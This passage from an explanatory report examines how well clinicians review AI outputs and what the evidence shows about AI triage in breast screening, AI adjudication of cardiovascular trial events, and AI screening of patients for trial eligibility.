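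Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted group. Algorithmic aversion may help explain why the physicians with access to the model did not score closer to it.

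*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) argues that such results challenge the old assumption in medical computing that a person with a computer will outperform either alone. It adds that these studies test isolated reasoning, not the full breadth of clinical work. Physicians in the 2024 trial could also ask the model whatever they liked, or nothing at all, whereas a reviewer has a finished output to approve, so the trial is only indirect evidence about review.

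### Making review work better

The usual remedies are training, warnings and explanations, but the evidence for them is weak. Preston and colleagues cite research across industries suggesting that neither training nor holding people accountable overcomes excessive trust in automation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably help either and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Remedies that change the reviewer's task are more promising.

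To counter automation bias, clinicians can record a judgment before seeing the AI result. This keeps the software from influencing the first reading and makes any disagreement visible, but the software can still influence the final decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, saw the AI result and could then revise their answers. They changed a category about as often because the software had drawn attention to something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the software was the main reason. A resident who became more confident in a wrong answer for that reason would be harder to correct later.

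Clinicians who read a case before seeing the model's answer take as long as they would without AI, so most of the time savings are lost. This adds little work for mammograms and trial endpoints, where clinicians already make independent judgments. For eligibility screening, clinicians would spend 15 to 20 minutes on each patient's record before looking at the model's answer. A hospital could instead have them do this for a sample of patients, to find out how much the model's answers influence its reviewers.

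Planted test errors are meant to keep reviewers vigilant. The hospital inserts outputs it knows are wrong, tells reviewers it will do this, and withdraws any they miss before those outputs can affect a patient. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, adding ten planted errors per 1,000 would make errors eleven times as common, which should give reviewers more reason to look carefully.

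The hospital can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and 30 real errors in the same batch. If real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 50, and the reviewers missed 20. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so they could have missed from about 7 to 53 real errors. The method also fails if the planted errors are unlike the real ones. For example, absurd drug doses are easy to invent but also easy to catch, so a high catch rate on them could lead the hospital to underestimate how many real errors its reviewers miss.

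A limit on workload addresses time pressure, but it helps only if someone decides whether outputs above the limit wait, go to another reviewer or, as in selective review, take effect unread. Preston and colleagues want organisations that rely on clinicians' checks to decide when review happens, how long it may take and what information the reviewer has.

### Measuring the effect of load

Trials are needed to test whether overworked reviewers miss more errors. Researchers could give each clinician a light load in some sessions and a heavy one in others, in random order, and count how many known errors the clinician misses. They would also vary how common the errors are and whether the clinician sees the AI result before making a judgment, to separate these two causes from workload. Researchers would also need to count the correct outputs that clinicians wrongly overturn, since a reviewer who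 rejects everything catches every error.

Such a trial would be large if the error rate were realistic. Researchers would need about 150 errors at each load to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 60%, and more if reviewers differed widely. If 30% of cases had wrong suggestions, as in the mammography experiment, this would take 500 outputs at each load. If 1% of cases had errors, it would take 15,000, or about 170 hours of reading at 41 seconds per examination. Short laboratory experiments can therefore measure automation bias, but hospitals will probably have to study vigilance during routine work, by planting errors over weeks or months.

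## What happens when no clinician reads a screening image

A breast screening programme could reduce its readers' workload by letting software clear the least suspicious images without a clinician looking at them. The risk is that the software clears a woman who has cancer, and the cancer is found only after she feels a lump.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Every programme has some, because radiologists miss cancers too and some tumours grow quickly between screens. If leaving scans unread by a clinician does harm, interval cancers should become more common. Other missed cancers would not be found until the next screening round, when they might be larger.

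In the main studies of AI in mammography, the number of readings fell by 44% to 70%. Only the 44% reduction took place in women's actual care, and there at least one human still read every mammogram.

### One radiologist instead of two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening to report on interval cancers. Its final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading and followed them for two years.

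In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading, which implies that nearly nine in ten women had a single reader.

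The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result narrowly met their criterion. It makes a large increase unlikely but doesn't show that AI lowers the rate. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

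Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because screening found more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The panel takes a more favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Either way, a higher detection rate is weaker evidence of safety than a lower interval cancer rate, and the other studies of AI triage report mainly detection.

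A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups of the MASAI trial, so the trial supports dropping the second reader for most women but cannot show what would happen if no radiologist read the scans. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same software on the control group's scans. The results could show how many cancers two radiologists found among women with low scores, which is roughly how many a programme would miss by leaving those scans unread.

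### The "normal" tag and the safety net

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, kept both radiologists for every examination. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" and provided what the researchers call a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these images without help. If she judged them clear, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and she had to reconsider her decision before accepting or rejecting the alert.

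For each of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the software. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts for these women and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The paper says all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have flagged some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

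With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Radiologists found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 4.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

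All these rates depend on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing whether to read each examination in the AI viewer. Some read the tagged examinations there and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not yet enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore contained a disproportionate number of easy cases. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have been read with or without the AI viewer. Before the adjustment, the recall rate was clearly higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. A check for remaining bias found little, but a randomised trial would not have needed this adjustment.

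In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers across both groups in the 262,055 examinations that software had tagged as normal, or one in about 5,800. At the measured mean of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would together spend about 126 hours reading these scans for each cancer found, compared with under four hours for Norwegian screening as a whole.

Seeing the tag may have made radiologists less likely to find cancer in tagged examinations. They found one cancer per 7,700 tagged examinations in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the control group, where the viewer did not display the tag. Automation bias would produce such a gap, but the comparison is based on 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, and readers' choice of viewer could also have contributed. If the tag does make radiologists less careful, having a human read tagged scans protects women less than it appears to.

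Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Compared with the control group, reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The higher detection came from the software's safety net, which helps with suspicious scans, so it does not support leaving tagged scans unread. A programme could keep the safety net and have radiologists read the tagged scans too, which would have found 20 more cancers in the AI group than leaving them unread. The calculation also leaves out any cancer in a tagged scan that both radiologists missed.

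### Unread scans in Córdoba

The Spanish AITIC trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real use. It applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the scan without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara scored the scan first. Scans scoring 1 to 7 were classed as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

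Because both strategies covered the same women, differences between groups of women cannot explain the results.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The number of readings fell by 63.6%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the 5% increase the researchers had set as their limit, so the AI strategy failed its test on recalls.

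The extra recalls add to radiologists' workload as well as affecting the women concerned. The recall rates and the number of women imply about 220 more recalls. The Norwegian figures on radiologists' time work out at about an hour for each recalled woman, or about 220 hours in total. At 41 seconds each, the 39,834 readings saved in Córdoba come to about 450 hours. On those assumptions, the extra recalls would use up about half the time saved.

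OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* reports that standard reading found 11 cancers among the 19,917 scans the software classified as normal. The software's errors did not harm those women, because two radiologists also read their scans. This second check also meant that the trial could not measure interval cancers, since any cancer that the software missed and the radiologists found was treated before it could surface later.

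ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a summary by Transpara's manufacturer, compares the 11 cancers with 54 that radiologists missed when they worked without AI. This comparison is unfair because it omits another 13 cancers that standard reading found but the AI strategy missed, in scans that radiologists had read with the software's help. Comparing all 24 with the 54 still favours the AI strategy. But as in Germany, the 54 extra cancers were found through AI support on the scans that radiologists did read. Leaving the other scans unread saved time but led to up to 11 missed cancers.

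Nine of the 11 cancers were in women screened with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image of the breast. Based on the workload figures, the software cleared about 9,100 tomosynthesis scans and 10,800 ordinary mammograms. Standard reading therefore found a cancer in about one in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans, compared with one in 5,400 cleared mammograms. Radiologists may see things in the layered images that this version of the software could not detect. The numbers are small, but results from ordinary mammography may not apply to programmes that use tomosynthesis.

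ScreenPoint Medical adds that in 91% of the missed cases, which would be ten of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer. A single reader would therefore have found about six of the 11. That reader would have had to read all 19,917 scans, which would take about 216 hours at the German pace for normal-tagged scans, or 36 hours per cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologist could do with that time. In a clinic with a long queue of women who have already found a lump, 36 hours might lead to several earlier diagnoses.

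### A million past examinations

The largest body of evidence comes from old scans. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a later version of the German software on Norwegian screening examinations from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had read each examination, and the cancer registry recorded which women were later diagnosed with cancer, so the researchers could count the cancers among the scans the software scored lowest.

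| Share of scans with the lowest scores | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

The 625 interval cancers in the lowest 70% were not diagnosed at screening, even though radiologists had read the scans. In most cases both readers had seen nothing suspicious, and in some the consensus meeting or further tests had cleared the woman. Nearly all of these women would have had the same result if a programme had left their scans unread, so doing so would not have caused 625 extra missed cancers.

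Many interval cancers are also invisible on the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found no sign of cancer in 69% of cases, even when they knew that one had appeared later. The cancers in Norway's low-scoring scans were more often aggressive types than those in the high-scoring scans, so many had probably grown quickly after the screen.

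Leaving 70% of scans unread would therefore have missed 107 cancers that radiologists found. If all interval cancers are counted as misses, sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. The 107 cancers were mostly small, with a median diameter of 10 mm for the invasive ones, but 18% of those with a recorded result had reached the lymph nodes. In 12 cases, both radiologists had independently given the scan a score of 3 or more out of 5, and the researchers concede that the software should probably have rated those scans as more suspicious.

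The risk of missing a cancer rises steeply as a programme leaves more scans unread. In the lowest-scoring half of the scans, radiologists had found one cancer per 24,000 examinations. They had found one per 2,400 between the 50th and 70th percentiles, and one per 460 between the 80th and 90th. By leaving only the lowest-scoring scans unread, a programme can get most of the reduction in workload with a small share of the missed cancers. The average for the whole unread group understates the risk among its highest-scoring scans.

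The Norwegian and German results for ordinary mammograms agree well, which is somewhat reassuring because the scans came from different countries. Norwegian radiologists found one cancer per 6,700 scans in the lowest 70%, compared with one per 5,800 among the German scans tagged as normal. The Córdoba study used different software and had a similar rate of one per 5,400, but that figure is based on only two cancers.

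The same software might also make up for some of the loss. If the programme had sent the 1% of scans that the software scored highest to a consensus meeting, the share of scans discussed would have risen only from 8.8% to 9.2%. The added scans would have included 96 that preceded an interval cancer and that neither radiologist had flagged. It is unclear how many of those cancers the meeting would have caught, because the researchers did not check whether the software had marked the right part of the breast, and radiologists often dismiss such cases. Among the 3% of scans that the software scored highest, 60 that preceded an interval cancer had a score of 2 from one radiologist and 1 from the other, and the programme had recalled only eight of those women.

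A live programme would also have to set its threshold in advance, whereas the Norwegian researchers could rank all the scans first and then draw the line at exactly 70%. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography software on past scans from British screening services and then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. Its scores on the new scans were distributed differently, and they had to reset the threshold. Such a shift wastes some time or lets through a few poor suggestions when a radiologist reads every scan, but if nobody reads the low-scoring scans, the programme could clear far more women than planned without anyone noticing.

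### Diabetic eye screening

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, has gone further than breast screening in doing without clinicians to read images. Staff at a primary care office photograph both eyes, and the IDx-DR software gives a result without a clinician. It recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or a new test in 12 months, and rejects photographs that are too poor to judge. Scotland's national eye screening programme has used automated grading since the early 2010s to clear photographs with no sign of disease, while human graders read the others.

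The FDA's decision on IDx-DR relied on a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. According to the agency's announcement, the software detected 87.4% of patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 89.5% of those who did not. If a clinic tested 1,000 people and 100 had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and send about 95 healthy people to a specialist. The specialist would correct the false alarms, but nobody would have to recheck the negative results. The patients it missed would learn they had the disease only at their next annual test or if their sight got worse.

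The eye study's miss rate of about one in eight and Norway's 1.8% measure different things. Experts at a specialist reading centre had graded every patient in the eye study, so its miss rate includes disease that an ordinary examiner might overlook. The 1.8% covers only cancers that radiologists had found. When interval cancers are included, 9.4% of the Norwegian cancers were in the lowest-scoring 70% of scans.

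The bigger difference is what patients would get without the software. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so for them the alternative to an imperfect test is often no test. Retinopathy also usually worsens slowly, and the next test is only a year away. A woman in a European breast screening programme already has two radiologists reading her mammogram, and her next invitation may not come for two or three years. Diabetic eye screening shows that a health service can run screening without a clinician reading every image, but not that women would be as safe if breast screening did the same.

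### The missing trial

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of studies up to 2025, concludes that the evidence to support AI as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist "has not been produced". The most direct way to produce it would be a randomised trial in which radiologists read low-risk scans in only one of two groups, and researchers count interval cancers in both. Both groups should have the same AI support for all other scans, so that better detection in those scans cannot hide cancers missed in the unread ones.

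No such trial appears to be running as of early October 2026. The largest current trials all keep human readers:

- AIMS Norway consists of two randomised trials, with targets of about 140,000 and 40,000 women. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* says that one radiologist reads the lower-risk scans and two read the others. In the larger trial, radiologists do not see the AI result until the consensus meeting, and they do not know whether a colleague is also reading the scan, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*.
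- EDITH, a British trial, plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. It compares double reading with two arrangements, one in which AI replaces the second reader and one in which it decides whether a scan needs one reader or two. At least one human reads every image, as ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025) records. Researchers will count interval cancers over three years, after the main analysis of detection and recalls.
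- BRAIx, an Australian trial, uses an AI reader alongside human readers. St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne's *Clinical trial to explore the use of artificial intelligence to improve breast* expects about 350,000 women to take part.

A trial in which no clinician read the scans would face legal obstacles in Germany and the United States, where rules require physicians to read every screening mammogram. ScreenPoint Medical also states that neither the FDA clearance nor the European certificate for its Transpara software covers using it to declare scans normal without a human reader.

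The size of the trial would be a harder problem. Among the Norwegian women in the lowest-scoring 70%, there were 0.88 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations. If nobody had read those scans, and all 107 cancers the radiologists found had instead become interval cancers, the rate would have risen 17%, to 1.03 per 1,000. A trial would need about 660,000 low-risk women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, which means screening about 1.9 million women in all, nearly three times as many as in EDITH.

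A smaller trial of 660,000 women, about 460,000 of them at low risk, could probably still rule out a rise in interval cancers of much more than a fifth. But a 17% rise would fall within the 20% margin that MASAI used, so a programme could miss all 107 of those cancers and still meet the criterion. Researchers would have to choose a stricter margin, and someone would first have to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for saving radiologists' time.

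Counting interval cancers would also miss part of the harm, because some of the 107 would be found only at the next screen. A trial that followed women through that screen and recorded the size and spread of the cancers found then would need fewer women to detect the same amount of harm, but it would take at least two more years.

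## What happens when a model decides who enters a trial and which events count

A misclassified heart attack in a drug trial usually harms the trial's result rather than the participant, whose own doctors have already treated him. The trial's conclusion can still be correct despite some errors of this kind.

### Events that skip the committee

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) tested the Auto-MACE system on the records of the PARADISE-MI trial. That trial compared sacubitril/valsartan with ramipril in 5,661 patients with a weakened heart or congested lungs after a heart attack. OpenAI's o1-mini language model classified each death, possible heart attack and possible stroke. A separate model, trained on events that physicians had already adjudicated, scored the confidence of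 each classification. The researchers compared the results with the decisions of the trial's clinical events committee.

| Event | Number | Confident classifications | Agreement when confident | Agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 455 | 315 (69%) | 97% | about 61% |
| Possible heart attacks | 659 | 301 (46%) | 89% | about 65% |
| Possible strokes | 167 | 136 (81%) | 88% | about 66% |

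The last column follows from the agreement across all events, which was 86% for deaths, 76% for heart attacks and 84% for strokes.

If the committee had reviewed only the uncertain events, 752 of the 1,281 (59%) would not have gone to the committee. The committee had disagreed with the software on roughly 60 of those 752, and more than half of these disagreements were over possible heart attacks. At the pace of Duke's committee, the physicians would have saved about 170 hours. Staff would still have had to collect the hospital records, because the software needs the same file as the physicians.

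The confidence score would have sent the committee 41% of the events, which contained about three-quarters of all the disagreements. That is close to the invented scorer in the 10,000-output example, which captured 80% of the errors in 40% of the outputs. Heart attacks were the weak point, since more than half of them would still have gone to physicians. One likely reason, given in Badrouchi's 2025 talk on the group's systems, *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication*, is that the software had trouble extracting troponin types and values from the files.

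The researchers also estimated the drug's effect twice, once with Auto-MACE's classifications and once with the committee's. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in the two arms, and a value below 1 favours the new drug. The ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.07) with Auto-MACE and 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05) with the committee. This is a weak test of Auto-MACE because the two drugs performed much alike. Random classification errors tend to shrink the measured difference between arms, so they barely change the ratio when the difference is already small.

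### Evidence from other trials

The heart failure trial DELIVER is a harder test because the drug reduced events by about a quarter. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe a study in which software classified 1,597 possible events from that trial. The software agreed with the committee on 83% by itself, and on 91% when physicians decided the 16% it flagged as uncertain. The hazard ratio was 0.76 with the software and 0.77 with the committee.

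Badrouchi gives a higher figure for DELIVER, 96% agreement when the software was confident. That figure can't cover all the events that would have skipped review, because the combined agreement would then have been about 97%. The combined agreement was 91%, so if physicians would have repeated the committee's decisions, the software agreed with the committee on about 89% of the events that nobody would have read. Around 140 disagreements would have stayed in the data, and the hazard ratio hardly changed.

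*Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a system trained on one trial to another, EUCLID, with only 20 example events for each type of endpoint. In the hybrid version of this system, ADAPT-CEC, people decide the 30% of events with the lowest certainty.

| Who decided | Endpoints classified correctly | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
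|---|---|---|
| Physicians | (reference) | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| ADAPT-CEC, with people deciding 30% | 95.6% | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.15) |
| ADAPT-CEC alone | 86.4% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| GPT-4 alone | 76.3% | 1.06 (0.95 to 1.19) |

Each version also classified more than 99% of non-endpoints correctly, but many of those non-endpoints may have been patients who had no event to classify. The paper reports 13,885 suspected events, which is also the number of patients who entered EUCLID, so it may have counted patients instead of events.

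EUCLID's two drugs also performed alike, so all four ratios lead to the same conclusion. The differences between the ratios would matter more in a trial with a borderline result. GPT-4 raised the ratio by about 4%. In a trial about as precise as EUCLID, a committee's count might give a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.99. A 4% rise would make the ratio 0.94, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.03, and the drug would no longer have a statistically clear benefit.

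*Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure* (Cunningham, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier, simpler model on 4,060 hospital stays from INVESTED, a trial of two influenza vaccines. The model, which came from a single health system, agreed with the trial's committee on 87% of stays. After further training on half of the INVESTED cases, it agreed on 93% of the others. The committee's own reviewers agreed with one another 94% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. In all these studies, some of the disagreements are presumably mistakes by the committee.

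Other software works at an earlier stage, when trial staff telephone participants to ask what has happened to them. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, trained a small model, Fu-LLM, to answer five questions about each call, such as whether the participant had died or had stayed in hospital. They tested it on 1,046 calls from a Chinese trial of heart scans. Fu-LLM identified all 22 deaths but also reported two that had not happened. Speech recognition caused at least one of these false reports by mistaking another Chinese word for "dead". Fu-LLM missed about one in nine hospital stays and sometimes counted an operation from before the trial as a new one.

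These answers help staff decide which medical records to request. The committee then adjudicates from those records and can correct a false report. But if the model misses a hospital stay, staff may never request the records, and the committee will not know there was anything to adjudicate. Using the model also saves little time. The median call lasted under two and a half minutes, so a person could listen to all 1,046 in roughly 50 hours, and whoever made the call has already heard the answers.

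### How errors change a trial's result

Suppose a trial has two arms of equal size, with 200 true events in the drug arm and 250 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.80. The table shows how different errors affect this ratio, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Errors | Drug arm | Control arm | Ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.96 |
| 10% of events missed in both arms | 180 | 225 | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
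| 50 false events added to each arm | 250 | 300 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| 100 false events added to each arm | 300 | 350 | 0.86 | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| 10% of events missed in the drug arm only | 180 | 250 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| 10% of events missed in the control arm only | 200 | 225 | 0.89 | 0.73 to 1.08 |

Missing the same share of events in both arms leaves the ratio unchanged but makes it slightly less precise, which a sponsor can make up for by running the trial a little longer. False events, such as a heart attack recorded when none happened, do more damage. The drug can't prevent them, so they fall equally on both arms and pull the ratio towards 1. Running the trial longer doesn't help, because it adds more false events along with the true ones.

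Before its extra training, the INVESTED model's errors were mainly false events. Its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 84%. Since only about a quarter of the hospital stays were for heart failure, it would have missed about 64 true events and added about 480 false ones. In a trial of a drug with a true ratio of 0.80, the same error rates would give an estimate of about 0.86. An agreement rate of 87% doesn't show this bias, because it counts missed and false events alike.

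Errors that differ between the arms can bias the estimated benefit in either direction. In the last two rows of the table, the software identifies about 95% of all true events, yet the benefit is exaggerated in one trial and hidden in the other.

Software that never sees the treatment assignment can still make different errors in each arm, because drugs can affect what appears in medical records. Sacubitril, for example, slows the breakdown of BNP, a hormone that doctors measure to help diagnose heart failure. A model that relied on high BNP would wrongly label more hospital stays as heart failure among patients taking the drug, making the drug look worse than it is. Physicians who know which drugs are being tested can disregard BNP in every patient. Aggarwal and Bhatt add that someone should check whether AI with access to large amounts of trial data could infer each patient's treatment.

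The direct safeguard is to compare the software's errors between trial arms. Shi and colleagues did this and found overall agreement of 93.4% in one arm and 93.9% in the other. When they analysed each question separately, however, agreement on whether participants were taking medication was associated with trial arm. This may be a chance finding, because the model made only about 37 errors on that question and the researchers tested many associations. Still, it shows that similar overall rates can hide a difference on one outcome.

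### When the committee's decision matters

Researchers can also study the effect of misclassified events without AI, because trials already have two human counts, one of the events that investigators report and one of the events that the committee confirms. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two counts in seven trials with 46,691 patients.

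Committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths, but only 62% to 88% of reported hospital stays for heart failure. Even so, reported and confirmed events gave similar hazard ratios for cardiovascular death, and for death and hospital stays combined. The hazard ratios were less similar for hospital stays alone.

In the AI studies, a hazard ratio that matches the committee's is poor evidence that the software classifies events accurately, because investigators' unreviewed reports would often have matched it too. Some trials may not need either a committee or software to replace it. Wandel and colleagues cite an estimate from stroke trials that adjudication costs more than £2,000 for each event it corrects.

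The committee is also an imperfect standard. In PARADIGM-HF, one of the seven trials, 36.7% of patients later died when the committee had confirmed their first reported hospital stay for heart failure, and 36.4% when it had rejected the stay. Among patients with no such stay, 14.2% died. Many of the rejected events were probably real. In PARAGON-HF, another of the trials, nearly 92% of rejections resulted from missing documentation. Rejecting real events reduces precision, as in the second row of the table. When the researchers used investigators' reports instead of the committee's decisions, the variance of the estimated effect fell by a median of 24% for hospital stays but rose by 11% for cardiovascular deaths.

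In PARAGON-HF, which compared sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone, the choice affected the conclusion. The result was borderline by the committee's count and nominally positive by the investigators' count. It was positive again when experts reconsidered the events under less strict criteria. In a trial this close, the definition of an event can matter as much as who or what applies it. Novartis sponsored all seven trials, sells sacubitril/valsartan and employs several of the paper's authors, so it had an interest in the more generous count. A model trained to imitate the original committee would have reproduced its rejections for missing paperwork and the borderline result.

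Wandel and colleagues think adjudication is more valuable when investigators know which treatment each patient receives, since that knowledge can influence what they report. It also matters more for events that are easy to misclassify, such as heart attacks and brief stroke-like attacks. Auto-MACE was least often confident about heart attacks, so software currently saves the least work on an endpoint that particularly needs checking.

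### Screening patients for a trial

Eligibility errors affect who can take part, how quickly the trial fills and which patients its results apply to. They happen before anyone assigns patients to an arm, so they cannot favour the drug or the control.

RECTIFIER, the $0.11-per-patient system mentioned earlier, has been tested more thoroughly than most eligibility tools. It uses GPT-4 to check the notes of heart-failure patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. In a test on past records, according to Aggarwal and Bhatt, its accuracy on the 13 criteria ranged from 97.9% to 100%, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. RECTIFIER identified 92.3% of eligible patients and correctly rejected 93.9% of the others, while staff identified 90.1% and rejected 83.6%. If 200 of 1,000 patients were eligible, RECTIFIER would miss about 15 and wrongly accept about 49, while staff would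 miss about 20 and wrongly accept about 131.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a later randomised test. The researchers assigned 4,476 patients to manual screening or to RECTIFIER. In the AI group, staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients the software had judged eligible. The people who then telephoned eligible patients did not know which method had selected each patient.

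| | RECTIFIER with a staff check | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Patients enrolled | 35 | 19 |

The percentages come from HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. Random assignment should have put about the same number of eligible patients in each group. The 174 extra patients therefore mostly reflect eligible people whom staff did not reach in time or wrongly rejected, or ineligible people whom the brief check in the AI group let through. The published counts do not separate these explanations.

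The lead author described the enrolment rate as almost double. With 54 enrolments in total, the true increase could be anywhere from about 5% to threefold. Three of the researchers hold shares in the company AIwithCare. Enrolling the wrong person could do more harm in a trial of an experimental drug than in this heart failure trial, which tested ways to get established treatments to patients.

Better screening doesn't always increase enrolment. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, cites a randomised trial of 20,707 patients in which an accurate model had no effect on enrolment. Recipients rejected 23.2% of its notifications, largely because the model lacked clinical facts that the protocol required. Wójcik and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that the time savings from TrialGPT, another matching tool, carry over to routine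 work at trial sites.

### Wrongly included and wrongly excluded

A patient wrongly accepted by software still faces several checks. In most trials, a clinician double-checks the people whom study staff consider eligible, and RECTIFIER's developers recommended keeping that step (Medical Xpress, 2024). The patient must then agree to take part and go through formal screening, which in a cancer trial includes an examination, blood tests and scans. According to Kern, about a quarter of cancer patients fail at that stage. Trial staff therefore already expect wrong inclusions, which mainly waste their time and that of patients.

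Formal screening could still miss some patients who were wrongly included. A blood test would reveal poor kidney function, but not that a patient had a severe reaction to a related drug nine years ago. If the only record of that reaction is an old letter that the software overlooked, the final check protects her only if the clinician reads the letter or asks her about past reactions.

When software wrongly rejects a patient, nobody checks the decision or telephones him, and he doesn't know he was considered. In the RECTIFIER trial, staff reviewed only the patients whom the software had accepted, so they could correct wrongful acceptances but not wrongful rejections. If the software rejected people more often when their records were short, scanned or in another language, the trial would enrol fewer of them, and doctors would know less about how the drug works in them.

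Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes one of the few studies to check the patients that screening software rejected. The software screened patients for a trial in amyloidosis, a rare disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. An investigator reviewed all 46 matches and judged 43 appropriate. Physicians reviewed a random 200 of the 1,446 rejected patients and agreed with the software on 198.

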